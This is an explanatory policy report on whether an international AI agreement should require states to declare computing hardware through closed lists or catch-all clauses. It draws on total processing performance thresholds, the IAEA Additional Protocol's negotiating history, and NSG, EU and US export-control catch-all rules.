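# Closed lists versus catch-all clauses for declaring AI computing hardware

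## What is the choice between a list and a catch-all?

In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal statement to a verifier about the items, sites or activities that an agreement covers. The verifier may be an international body or the other party. An international agreement that limits AI would probably require states to declare their AI computing hardware, and its drafters would have to decide how to describe that hardware. They could write a closed list, and states would not have to declare anything that isn't on it. Or they could write a catch-all clause, which also covers unlisted hardware that meets a general condition based, for example, on what the hardware does or how much computing power it adds up to.

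No such agreement is in force, so the evidence on how each wording would work comes from draft treaty texts, US export rules for AI chips, and older regimes, especially the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

### What a declaration is for

A declaration gives the verifier something to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the work of checking AI rules into two jobs: confirming that a state's declared (self-reported) uses of computing power comply with the rules, and confirming that no undeclared uses exist. For the second job, the verifier has to account for everything that happens in the data centres it knows about and establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

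Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that the state had to declare. IAEA training slides link correctness to the assurance that nobody has diverted declared nuclear material, and completeness to the assurance that no undeclared material exists. The IAEA (2013) described checking both as its right and obligation under comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Inspectors once concentrated on the sites that states had declared. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material in some states with comprehensive agreements, the agency put more weight on completeness. This effort led to the 1997 model for the Additional Protocol, which widens what a state must declare and relies on closed lists in its annexes.

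Whether a declaration is complete depends on how the treaty words the duty to declare. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines undeclared nuclear material as material that a state's agreements require it to declare but that it has not declared. The same would hold for chips. If the treaty does not cover a warehouse full of powerful processors, a declaration that omits the warehouse is still complete, and the verifier has no violation to report.

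### The hardware, and how to measure it

AI agreements focus on hardware because inspectors can find and count it much more easily than algorithms or data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier AI development takes thousands of them. A small number of firms make the chips, so tracking new chips is also feasible. The paper acknowledges that improving algorithms weaken this argument. They allow a given amount of computation to produce a more capable model, so a hardware threshold that looks cautious when the agreement is signed may look lax a few years later.

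The chips in question are accelerators, which do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known families. A server is a machine that holds several accelerators alongside ordinary processors and memory. A common NVIDIA design has eight H100 chips. A cluster is a group of servers joined by a fast network so they can work on the same job.

The boundaries of a cluster are harder to define than those of a chip. A draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats chips as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on tasks together over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be a large enough cluster to fall under the treaty's rules.

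Accelerators differ so much in power that a count of chips is a poor measure of what a state has. US export control uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US agency that runs export controls on such goods:

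TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts that as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The TPP of a chip with several processing units is the sum of the units' TPPs.

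An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work in different number formats on one scale. In the agency's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. Speeds that depend on skipping the zeros in sparse data do not count. TPP is based on the highest rate the manufacturer claims, so anyone with the datasheet can work it out, but the chip may perform well below this theoretical peak in practice.

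One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, or 15,840 TPP. The draft treaty on the book's website sets its cluster threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP. Scher and colleagues estimate that this many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a US export rule of November 2026 sets a much larger threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, which works out to about 758 H100s.

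### Four ways to word the duty

Drafters have four basic wordings to choose from. The treaty sentences below are invented, and real ones would need definitions and exceptions.

The narrowest wording names products:

> "Each Party shall declare every NVIDIA H100, NVIDIA H200 and Google TPU v6e on its territory."

A reader can apply this sentence without an engineer's help. But it starts to go out of date when a manufacturer releases its next model, so drafters tend to use a looser phrase. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), summarizing a January 2026 rule on exports to China, described the chips covered as "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", together with less advanced ones. A reader needs some measure of performance to know what counts as an equivalent.

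A parametric entry supplies the measure and drops the names:

> "Each Party shall declare every integrated circuit on its territory with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more."

The main US entry for AI chips, known as 3A090, has this form. In February 2025, its upper tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times that threshold. The tier also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres) was 5.92 or more, so making a chip smaller was not enough to avoid the controls.

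An aggregate-capability clause looks at what the chips add up to:

> "Each Party shall declare every group of chips, whether or not Annex I lists them, that share a site or a network and have a combined total processing performance above 250,000."

The words "whether or not Annex I lists them" make this a catch-all clause. Without those words, a state could fill a building with unlisted chips and the total would stay at zero.

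An end-use clause turns on purpose:

> "Each Party shall declare any computing hardware on its territory, whether or not Annex I lists it, that its operator uses or intends to use to train advanced AI models."

This sentence contains no technical description, so it covers hardware of any design. But someone has to decide which models are "advanced" and what an operator intends.

Three imaginary holdings show how the results differ. The first is a single accelerator with a TPP of 6,000, released after the treaty was signed, that a university uses to train small models. The second is a hall of 100 chips, each with a TPP of 4,000, training a large language model. The third is a group of 100 H100s that a weather service uses for forecasting without AI.

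| Wording | One new chip, TPP 6,000 | 100 chips of TPP 4,000, training a large model | 100 H100s, forecasting weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named products | No duty | No duty | Declare |
| Parametric entry | Declare | No duty | Declare |
| Aggregate capability | No duty (6,000) | Declare (400,000) | Declare (1,584,000) |
| End use | Depends on "advanced" | Declare | No duty |

Lists and catch-alls therefore differ in degree. A parametric entry is a closed list, because a state does not have to declare a chip below the threshold. Yet it also covers products that do not exist when the parties sign, which is much of what people want from a catch-all. From the first wording to the last, more is left to decide after signature. Naming products settles nearly everything in advance. A parametric entry leaves a calculation, and an aggregate clause leaves a calculation plus a judgement about which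 chips belong together. Under an end-use clause, almost every case requires a judgement about facts that no datasheet contains. A wider clause does not always cover more. The aggregate clause misses the lone new chip, and the end-use clause misses the weather service's H100s, which the service could switch to AI work at short notice.

Actual rules mix these wordings. Even the US parametric entry, as it stood in February 2025, depended partly on purpose, because it excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers had not designed or marketed for data centres. The November 2026 rule applies to chips already on the control list when the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre serving certain customers, and when the computing power provided to those customers exceeds the aggregate threshold. It covers only listed chips and related listed items, so it is not a catch-all in the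 sense used here, but it has the two conditions that an AI catch-all would probably use.

### Licensing a sale and declaring a stock

Most of the practical experience with catch-all clauses comes from export control. Governments publish lists of goods that need an export licence. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in 2024 that governments add catch-alls to these lists because technology changes quickly and some products fall outside the technical thresholds but are still suited to the uses that the rules aim to prevent. For example, one EU clause from 2021 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter who becomes aware of such an intention must inform the national authority, which may then stop the export.

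This duty makes one exporter seek permission for one transaction. The exporter has a customer and a contract, and can ask questions before the goods leave. The US also licenses AI chips by transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to attach a purchase order, and will generally license no more than the quantity on that order. Officials can decide the case without knowing how many chips the buyer's country holds in total.

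A declaration catch-all would require a state to report that total, or the part of it that meets the condition. Some of the chips will have arrived years before the treaty, and others will never have crossed a border. Many belong to private companies, so a government would first have to require those companies to report to it, and its declaration could be only as reliable as their answers. There would also be no sale to prompt a check on how the chips are used. An operator can switch a cluster from one kind of work to another in an afternoon, and under an end-use clause that switch alone could make the hardware declarable. Under export rules, an exporter is responsible for what it knows about its own buyer, but a treaty would have to specify whether a state is in breach when a company knew what its cluster was doing and the ministry did not.

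The gap has narrowed. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule also covers later changes of use, and that data centres already providing the service in question must get a licence within 90 days to continue. This brings installed hardware under a licensing rule, though still operator by operator and only for one group of customers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of the most advanced chips to a registry. Adding up the transfers would give a running estimate of who holds which chips, if someone also counted those sold before the registry opened. For now, export control is good evidence of how companies and officials cope with catch-all wording, but weak evidence of whether anyone could check a national total.

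### Three tests

This report compares the wordings on three tests. Legal certainty is whether a state can tell in advance, from the text, if it must declare a given piece of hardware. Ease of evasion is how easily a state or company can keep useful computing power outside the duty, for example by redesigning a chip to fall just below a threshold or by splitting a cluster between sites. Checkable completeness is whether a verifier can establish that a declaration includes everything that must be declared. These tests can conflict. A precise threshold makes it clear what must be declared, which also helps a dishonest state design hardware to fall just below it. A broad clause closes that gap but may leave the verifier with no fixed set of objects to look for.

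## Why did nuclear inspectors get closed lists, and how have they worked?

The nearest precedent for a declaration of AI hardware is the Additional Protocol, under which states report equipment and industrial activity to the IAEA as well as nuclear material. Its drafters settled on two closed lists for equipment, even though they had good reason to prefer broad wording. As Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) recount in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but ran a secret weapons programme anyway, partly in buildings next to ones that IAEA inspectors were visiting.

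Lists of this kind are unusual in nuclear safeguards. Goodman and Stern, in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, point out that comprehensive safeguards agreements define their requirements by function, so they apply to any technology for making or using nuclear material. A state that invents a new way to enrich uranium still has to declare the uranium. The lists cover related items and activities, such as the factories that make enrichment equipment, so a gap in them doesn't remove the duty to declare the material itself. An agreement that covered only AI chips would have no equivalent general duty to limit the effect of gaps in its list.

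### What the two lists cover

Annex I lists 15 activities, nearly all of them manufacturing. They include making rotor tubes for the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium, making control rods for reactors, and making machines that chop up spent fuel. The state must describe "the scale of operations" at each location engaged in one of these activities. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the model text, which gives a state 180 days from the protocol's entry into force to make its first declaration. Updates are due by 15 May each year. The IAEA is not allowed to check this information systematically, but it can ask to visit a location to resolve a question or an inconsistency.

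Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials in seven groups, from reactors to uranium conversion plants. Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, a state must report which listed items it exported, in what quantity, when, and where the recipient intends to use them. The importing state has to confirm a shipment only if the IAEA asks. The drafters took Annex II from the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of states that agree on common rules for nuclear-related exports, because they did not want to negotiate a new list. According to Mayhew's *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, a German delegate said he was sure the IAEA's Board of Governors would not want anyone to spend years going over the list again.

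Many Annex II entries contain the phrase "especially designed or prepared", which comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and limits an entry to items made for nuclear use. For example, the EU's *Additional Protocol* (1999), which follows the model, covers metal pressure vessels especially designed or prepared to hold a reactor core and able to withstand the coolant's pressure. A similar vessel built for a chemical plant falls outside the entry.

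Other entries rely on measurements, so an engineer can apply them without asking what anyone intended. Graphite counts as nuclear-grade if it has impurities of less than five parts per million of boron equivalent and a density above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre. A hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling radioactive material by remote control, counts if it has a volume of at least six cubic metres and shielding equivalent to at least half a metre of dense concrete.

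Neither list gives inspectors an inventory of equipment. The IAEA secretariat (its staff) proposed one in January 1992. States with comprehensive agreements would have reported their current stocks of sensitive equipment by location, along with their production and trade. In the second volume of the same review, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) report that Russia supported the proposal and Japan opposed it. Canada objected to reporting production, and the United States objected to reporting either production or inventories. By May 1992, the secretariat had dropped both production and inventories from the proposal. Annex I later restored reporting on production, but not the general inventory. A state must describe the buildings on its nuclear sites, but it does not have to keep the IAEA informed of how many listed machines it owns. If an AI agreement required a count of installed chips,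 states would therefore have to provide information that they refused to give for nuclear equipment.

### How the wording narrowed

The secretariat had written three drafts of the protocol before a committee of member states, known as Committee 24, negotiated it between July 1996 and April 1997. The first draft would have made states describe their activities at any other location "directly related to the operation of facilities". This was close to a catch-all clause and, read literally, might have covered a company that supplied a reactor with ordinary pumps. By the third draft, the secretariat had limited the duty to "specified items" and added a list of 16, which the Board could extend by a two-thirds majority.

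It is uncertain how open the first draft was, because Rosenthal and colleagues also refer to a list in it, which may have defined the general phrase more narrowly. But the secretariat had clearly accepted a list before the committee began its work. In a 1996 paper, it said it wanted comprehensive declarations without burdening states with excessive or irrelevant requests, and that it was not asking for information beyond a state's reach. The first two drafts had also included an explicit category for exports of dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and non-nuclear uses, but the secretariat dropped it.

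The committee then argued about how far the listed items should extend. In October 1996, the United States wanted the enrichment entries to cover equipment that separates the isotopes of light elements, since someone could adapt it to enrich uranium. Germany replied that governments could not be expected to recognise every non-nuclear technology that could be adapted in this way. The chairman's next draft left both options open by putting "capable of" and "for" in brackets before the words "enriching nuclear material". The first wording would have covered any equipment that could enrich nuclear material, and the second only equipment intended to do so. In January 1997, Canada proposed a list that dropped both phrases and referred to the technical descriptions in Annex II.

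Germany's objection is about both legal certainty and completeness. A government can't honestly say it has declared everything if it can't identify all the adaptable equipment on its territory.

Purpose was just as hard to define. Belgium proposed limiting the export reports to items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear uses. The US delegation objected that such phrases create a subjective test that depends on what the exporting country believes or intends, and said it preferred technical parameters. Mayhew notes that the committee declined to put the phrase in Annex II's title. The phrase still appears in many of the annex's entries because the borrowed NSG list already contained it.

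A dispute about heavy water exposed a more serious problem with defining items by their end use. Canada's list covered the production of heavy water "for nuclear reactor use". Australia, Austria, Greece and France wanted to remove those words. They described two states with identical heavy water plants, where only one state had a CANDU reactor, a type that runs on heavy water. That state would have to report its plant, while the other could stay silent because it had no obvious nuclear use for heavy water, even though its plant would be harder to explain. The committee removed the words, and the final entry depends on the ratio of deuterium to hydrogen. An end-use clause for AI hardware would carry the same risk, because a state could hide its duty to declare a data centre by concealing what the data centre was for.

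General wording did not always favour the inspectors. Earlier drafts required states to report annual production and production capacity at each location. The United States argued that a large gap between the two could point to undeclared activity, but Brazil regarded the figures as sensitive, and Germany thought order-of-magnitude estimates would be enough. Switzerland suggested replacing the whole item with "a general profile of its nuclear industry". The chairman settled on "scale of operations", and Rosenthal and colleagues found no discussion of what it meant. Because the phrase was vague, states that had to report an activity on the closed list could choose how much to reveal about it.

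The lists were closed largely to limit costs for industry. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that states could agree only by reducing the protocol's impact and cost, and that the content of the two lists is perhaps the clearest example. The secretariat itself moved towards lists, and the United States, which pushed for wider coverage of enrichment equipment, had opposed a general inventory four years earlier, so the record does not show a simple contest between inspectors who wanted a catch-all and states that wanted a list.

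### Which signs were strong enough to list

The secretariat's list of 16 included the manufacture of three materials that have nuclear uses but are not nuclear material. Beryllium can reflect neutrons back into a reactor core. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons, which makes it useful in control rods. Tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, increases the explosive yield of some nuclear weapons.

Richard Hooper, then a senior IAEA safeguards official, told the committee that the aim had been to list all known processes for obtaining nuclear material and identify their indicators. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) quotes him as saying that some indicators were "necessary and sufficient conditions for the presence of a process producing nuclear material", while others were "only indicative of such a process".

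Hooper placed beryllium in the second group. Reactors can use other reflectors, such as water, and beryllium has non-nuclear uses, so whether a state produces beryllium does not establish whether it has a reactor. Similarly, boron-10 is used to control reactors and prevent accidental chain reactions, but Hooper said that it did not necessarily imply any non-peaceful activity.

Tritium is harder to classify. It is rare in nature, and in practice people make it in reactors. Hooper said that its existence indicated that nuclear material was present somewhere. This makes tritium close to a sufficient sign of nuclear material, but not a necessary one, since a state could enrich uranium for a bomb without producing any tritium.

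The committee disagreed about tritium more than about the other two. Australia, Algeria, New Zealand and Austria wanted to list the facilities that recover it. They argued that tritium was an important ingredient of boosted fission weapons, which a reasonably competent first-time developer could build. Japan had argued earlier that tritium was useful only to a state that already had atomic bombs, and that stronger safeguards would prevent states from reaching that point. Canada and France also wanted to leave it out. Japan, Canada and France are all on Mayhew's list of places that have produced tritium, although the published accounts do not connect this with their positions.

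The committee left out all three materials. The chairman said there was too little support for them and encouraged states to volunteer the information. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the secretariat as making a strong case for all three, but the words Mayhew quotes clearly distinguish tritium from the other two. If the committee had followed Hooper's distinction, tritium might well have stayed on the list, but the need for consensus seems to have mattered more.

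Accelerators fall between Hooper's two groups. They are nearly necessary for training a frontier AI model, but their presence does not prove that someone is training one, because the same chips can forecast the weather. An AI list restricted to conclusive signs would contain very little, so drafters would have to accept the sort of dual-use entry that the nuclear committee rejected.

### The open-ended duties beside the lists

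The protocol also contains duties that don't depend on an equipment list. Article 2.a.(i) covers research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that does not involve nuclear material, because engineers can develop a centrifuge to an advanced level before they put any uranium in it. A state must give the location and a general description of any such work that it funds, authorises or controls, or that someone carries out on its behalf, including work abroad.

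The definition names seven areas, including enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, which means separating plutonium or uranium from spent fuel. It excludes basic science and applications in several fields, such as medicine and agriculture. Within those limits, the duty applies to any design, including ones that nobody had thought of in 1997. It works much like an end-use clause, because whether research must be declared depends on what it is meant to develop.

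Article 2.b.(i) extends the duty to private research with no state involvement, but only for enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain nuclear wastes. The state must make "every reasonable effort" to provide this information. If a company hides a project from a government that has made proper inquiries, the government has arguably met its obligation. An AI agreement could divide responsibility for information about company-owned chips in the same way, but a declaration could then omit important hardware without putting the state in breach.

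States had trouble applying the research duty. The first guidelines, in 1997, did little more than repeat the wording of the protocol. By the time of the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), both the agency and the states had found this inadequate. The new guidelines separate basic research from declarable research with two questions:

- If the research succeeds, will it have a direct application?
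- Is that application, at least in part, directly related to developing one of the listed nuclear processes?

A state should report a study that measures chemical reaction rates for use in a new reprocessing method, because both answers are yes. It does not have to report similar chemistry aimed at recovering an isotope for medicine, because the second answer is no. Computer simulations can also count, as in one of the guidelines' hypothetical examples, a university project to write software that calculates how fuel burns up in a reactor.

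Safety research is less clear-cut. States must declare work on preventing accidental chain reactions, but not work on the long-term health effects of radiation. According to the guidelines, they cannot cover every case and states will still have to use judgement. They are not legally binding, and they advise states to consult the agency informally when in doubt. A state therefore can't always tell from the text whether it has to declare a project. This uncertainty creates a modest burden, because the protocol requires only a general description and a cautious state can report a doubtful project in a few lines.

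Under Article 2.c, a state must amplify or clarify any information it has provided under Article 2 if the IAEA asks, so far as this is relevant to safeguards. This duty covers only information the state has already provided. Article 2.b.(ii) separately allows the IAEA to ask about activities at places outside a nuclear site if it thinks they may be functionally related to the site.

Goodman and Stern describe how officials use these powers. If trade data point to a nuclear-related export that is missing from a state's declaration, the official responsible for that country may write to the state under Article 2.c. The official can also use Article 4.d, which sets out how to resolve questions and inconsistencies, and may request access to a location. The IAEA looks for undeclared activity more generally by comparing declarations with other sources. These comparisons partly make up for the narrowness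 of the lists, but only if an omission leaves a trace that the agency can find.

### Lists that nobody has amended

The drafters expected the lists to go out of date. Article 16.b allows the Board to amend either annex on the advice of a working group of experts, which any member state may join. An amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it, and individual states do not have to approve it. Some states had asked for a right of approval, and others for a vote in the General Conference, where every member has a seat. The committee rejected both. Its chairman said the annexes would need more frequent review than the rest of the text.

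The Board has apparently never used the amendment procedure. Goodman and Stern wrote in 2023 that nobody had formally proposed amending either annex, and the NPT Briefing Book of April 2026 still reprints the 1997 model protocol. The NSG, however, has kept revising its own list, and in 2004 it added a catch-all clause to its export guidelines. *Panel Discussion* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023), a summary of an expert panel, identifies ten items that the NSG has added to its list but Annex II lacks. The NSG added four of them in 1997, the year the Board approved the protocol.

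One of the more important gaps concerns electromagnetic separators, which enrich uranium in the form of uranium tetrachloride. Annex I covers the manufacture of these separators, but Annex II does not cover the specialised equipment that produces uranium tetrachloride from uranium dioxide.

Neither annex covers accelerator-driven systems, which use a particle accelerator to supply neutrons to a core that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Mayhew cites a 2013 Swedish report that estimated one such system could produce three to four kilograms of plutonium a year. At that rate, it could produce eight kilograms in two to three years, which the IAEA treats as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive.

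A list that isn't amended can also keep entries that have stopped being useful. Nuclear-grade graphite has become much easier to obtain since 1997, and Mayhew suggests experts might now decide that reports about it no longer help inspectors.

The only serious attempt at a review came from Committee 25, which the Board established in 2005 with a two-year mandate to find ways to strengthen safeguards. In 2006, the secretariat proposed that the committee recommend a working group on the annexes. The committee met six times but could not agree on any recommendations, which Mayhew attributes partly to its political character. Because it deadlocked on every subject, its failure is weak evidence that states objected to particular changes in the lists.

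Other obstacles are more specific to lists. According to Sevini and colleagues, some states may fear an amendment would force them to change their domestic legal instruments. The secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to act first. Goodman and Stern add that the passage of time has made a procedure that was meant to be simple look like a significant hurdle.

The history of the borrowed list suggests that its legal status affects whether it gets updated. From 1993, states could voluntarily report exports to the IAEA using a version of the NSG list. The Board updated this voluntary list in 1994 and 1996. After states began to take on a binding duty, the updates stopped for both versions. Two updates are not much evidence, and the voluntary scheme also lost much of its purpose once the protocol existed. Still, an amendment procedure that looks easy may go unused for decades.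 This could be a bigger problem for an AI agreement, because new accelerators appear much more often than new ways to enrich uranium.

### Omissions and the level of detail

The closed lists have not removed all doubt about what to declare. Sevini and colleagues report that states sometimes leave out parts and components of larger plants because they do not think they have to declare them. The same can happen with components sent to a laboratory or pilot project rather than a full facility. The panel gave no figures, so the scale of the problem is unknown. The omissions it described look like differences of interpretation, but an inspector cannot easily distinguish them from deliberate concealment by reading a declaration.

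The panel asked whether a revised list should have very specific entries, for accuracy, or general ones, for comprehensiveness, but it did not choose. Annex II contains both, and Mayhew finds faults in each. The section on fuel fabrication plants does not specify the equipment it covers, so exporters may report too little. The entry for the pumps that circulate a reactor's primary coolant is too specific. It refers to a US engineering standard that has changed since 1997. Exporters who follow the old standard may miss pumps that the new one covers, or report pumps that it no longer covers.

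As one remedy, Mayhew considers treating the entries as illustrations, so that states would report every primary coolant pump made for nuclear use, whatever standard it met. The entry would then depend on the words "especially designed or prepared" instead of an ageing engineering code, and exporters would again face the kind of test that the US delegation called subjective in 1997.

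## How do catch-all clauses work in export control?

The Additional Protocol borrowed its list from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) but has no catch-all clause. The NSG added one in 2004, alongside its lists, to cover unlisted goods that may help someone make a nuclear weapon. EU and US export laws have similar clauses. All of these clauses rely on an exporter who can find out something about the buyer and a government that can stop the sale.

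### Why suppliers looked beyond their lists

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought industrial goods that nuclear export lists did not cover, or that fell below the lists' technical thresholds, and used them to build equipment it could not have bought openly. One of its uranium enrichment methods relied on large electromagnets. The United States had used the same method in the 1940s and then abandoned it, and suppliers had largely stopped thinking of it as a risk.

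The NSG first responded in 1992 by adding a second list, which covers dual-use goods and falls under what is now Part 2 of its guidelines. This closed many of the gaps that Iraq had used, but a buyer could still look up the thresholds and order something slightly less capable. Lists of dual-use goods also cover more harmless trade as they grow. Héau, Maletta and Brockmann (2025), in *Export Control*, give the example of triethanolamine, a common ingredient of soap and cosmetics that is also a precursor of mustard gas. Because it is on a control list, an exporter may need a licence to ship it to a soap factory.

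A catch-all clause is meant to stop the sale of any product to a weapons programme without restricting sales to civilian buyers such as a soap factory. The EU's first dual-use regulation, in 1994, included one. By 2004, investigators had exposed the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, which sold enrichment technology to several states. That year, as Héau and colleagues note, the UN Security Council for the first time required every member state to have adequate export controls, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) adopted its own catch-all in Göteborg.

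### The NSG clause, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 5 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Part 2 guidelines is a catch-all clause. Under it, members should make sure that their national law requires an authorisation for transfers of unlisted items that "are or may be intended, in their entirety or in part," to contribute to a "nuclear explosive activity".

The words "are or may be intended" make purpose the test but don't specify whose purpose counts. The buyer could be a trading company that only wants to resell the goods, while its customer wants to use them to build a bomb. "May be" removes the need to prove the intention but sets no minimum probability. On a literal reading, the clause would therefore cover almost any industrial pump, since there is always some chance that the buyer is lying. National law has to set a limit, usually by specifying what the exporter must know, or what the government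 must have told it, before the duty applies.

The phrase "in their entirety or in part" covers mixed use. If a company orders 100 pumps and plans to send ten of them to a weapons laboratory, it can't defend the order on the grounds that the other 90 are going elsewhere. The phrase arguably also covers a machine tool that makes car parts for most of the week and bomb parts for one afternoon. Similar wording would be useful in an AI agreement, because operators routinely divide a cluster among many jobs and customers.

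The NSG's guidelines define a nuclear explosive activity to include research, development, design, manufacture, construction, testing and maintenance of a nuclear explosive device or its components, so the catch-all clause applies long before anyone assembles a weapon. The clause covers unlisted goods, but for fewer purposes than the rule for listed dual-use goods, which members should also refuse for fuel-cycle work that is not subject to IAEA inspection. If an unlisted pump is going to an uninspected enrichment plant, an official who relies only on the NSG's wording has to connect the plant with a weapon before the clause applies.

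The guidelines are a political commitment, not a treaty, and members implement the catch-all clause "in accordance with their domestic licensing practices". The group encourages members to share information about catch-all denials. For listed dual-use goods, it expects them to notify each other of refusals and consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. A buyer who fails to get an unlisted pump in one country can try another, where officials may not know about the first attempt. Governments have a reason to keep some refusals secret, because a refusal can reveal what their intelligence services know about the buyer.

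### From suspicion to a licence

Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, turns this kind of general condition into duties for particular people. It applies to dual-use items that are not in Annex I, the EU's control list. The relevant uses are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods exported illegally from a member state.

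The article begins with a notice trigger. An exporter needs a licence once the national authority tells it that its goods are or may be intended for one of these uses, regardless of what the exporter knew or believed. The condition is as broad as the NSG's, but the authority has already applied it to the case, so the exporter doesn't have to interpret it.

Under the knowledge trigger, by contrast, an exporter who is aware that its goods are intended for one of these uses must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. This trigger omits the words "or may be", so the exporter does not have to report a mere possibility. A further paragraph allows member states to require a licence whenever the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" such a use.

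The American equivalent is Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. Its nuclear section applies to any item under US export jurisdiction, including ordinary goods that aren't on a control list. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the item will be used, directly or indirectly, in nuclear explosive activities. Use in certain nuclear work outside IAEA inspection is a separate ground for requiring a licence, so officials do not have to connect an uninspected enrichment plant with a weapon.

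US law defines knowledge broadly, to include awareness of a high probability. The authorities can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes examples of "red flags", such as a buyer who declines routine installation and training. A company that sees a red flag has to look into it before going ahead. If there are none, it may generally rely on what the customer says. The broad definition covers some of what the EU would call suspicion. Knowledge also creates the licence requirement directly, without the official decision needed under the basic EU rule.

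Part 744 also has a notice trigger. The bureau can inform a single company, or change the regulations to inform everyone, that a certain export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of misuse. A company that has received no notice must still comply with the knowledge rule. In August 2022, NVIDIA disclosed that the US government had told it to obtain a licence before exporting A100 or H100 chips to China or Russia, because of the risk of military use. The notice also covered future NVIDIA chips that roughly matched or exceeded the A100's performance. It served as a quick substitute while officials drafted the parametric entry 3A090, which the bureau published within two months and which applied to every manufacturer.

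The US system also lists buyers, on the Entity List. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed buyer the items specified in its entry, which often include goods that are not on the control list, and does not have to work out what the buyer intends. The list is much easier to apply than an end-use test, although a listed buyer can set up a new company under another name. Other sections of Part 744 cover supercomputers and advanced chip factories, and the November 2026 rule on data centres follows the same general approach.

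In May 2026, Britain introduced a control that applies only when the government notifies the exporter. *Export controls alert* (2026), by the Norwegian law firm Wikborg Rein, describes the rules, which are meant to stop unlisted goods from reaching sanctioned countries through third countries. Previously, the government could warn an exporter about this risk, but the exporter could ship anyway. Now an exporter who receives a notice must apply for a licence, and shipping without one is a crime. The responsible office does not accept applications from companies that have not received a notice. This makes it unusually clear when the duty begins, but the control can cover only sales that officials already know about.

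Once an exporter applies, officials look at the particular sale. Under Part 744's nuclear section, they consider whether the goods suit the stated use, whether that use makes sense for this buyer, and whether the buyer has a history of clandestine procurement. In the EU, the authority must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical transaction and, if one has, consult that state. The authority may still approve the sale, but it must explain why.

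The table compares the duties of an exporter whose unlisted goods may be going to a nuclear weapons programme.

| What the exporter has | Basic EU rule | EU state with the suspicion rule | US Part 744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | May ship | May ship | May ship |
| Grounds for suspicion | No duty to report | Needs a licence | Must inquire; needs a licence if the facts amount to knowledge |
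| Awareness of the use | Must notify; authority decides whether to require a licence | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Official notice | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

### An unlisted pump

Suppose a European manufacturer receives an order for 40 vacuum pumps. Uranium enrichment plants use such pumps, but so do factories that coat lenses or freeze-dry food. The EU list covers large vacuum pumps that meet all three of its conditions, including an inlet at least 380 millimetres wide. The pumps in this order have 250-millimetre inlets, and no other entry covers them. If nothing about the order is unusual, the company can ship them without a licence.

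The buyer is a trading company that says the pumps are for a food plant. It declines installation and training, which food companies normally want, and asks for delivery to a freight forwarder's warehouse. The sales manager becomes suspicious. A manufacturer in Italy, which has adopted the suspicion rule, would now need a licence. Germany has not adopted that rule, and Article 4 does not yet require a manufacturer there to do anything, because it suspects a forbidden use but isn't aware of one. It can ask the German authorities for advice, and a careful company would. An American company would have to question the buyer, and could not protect itself by deciding not to ask.

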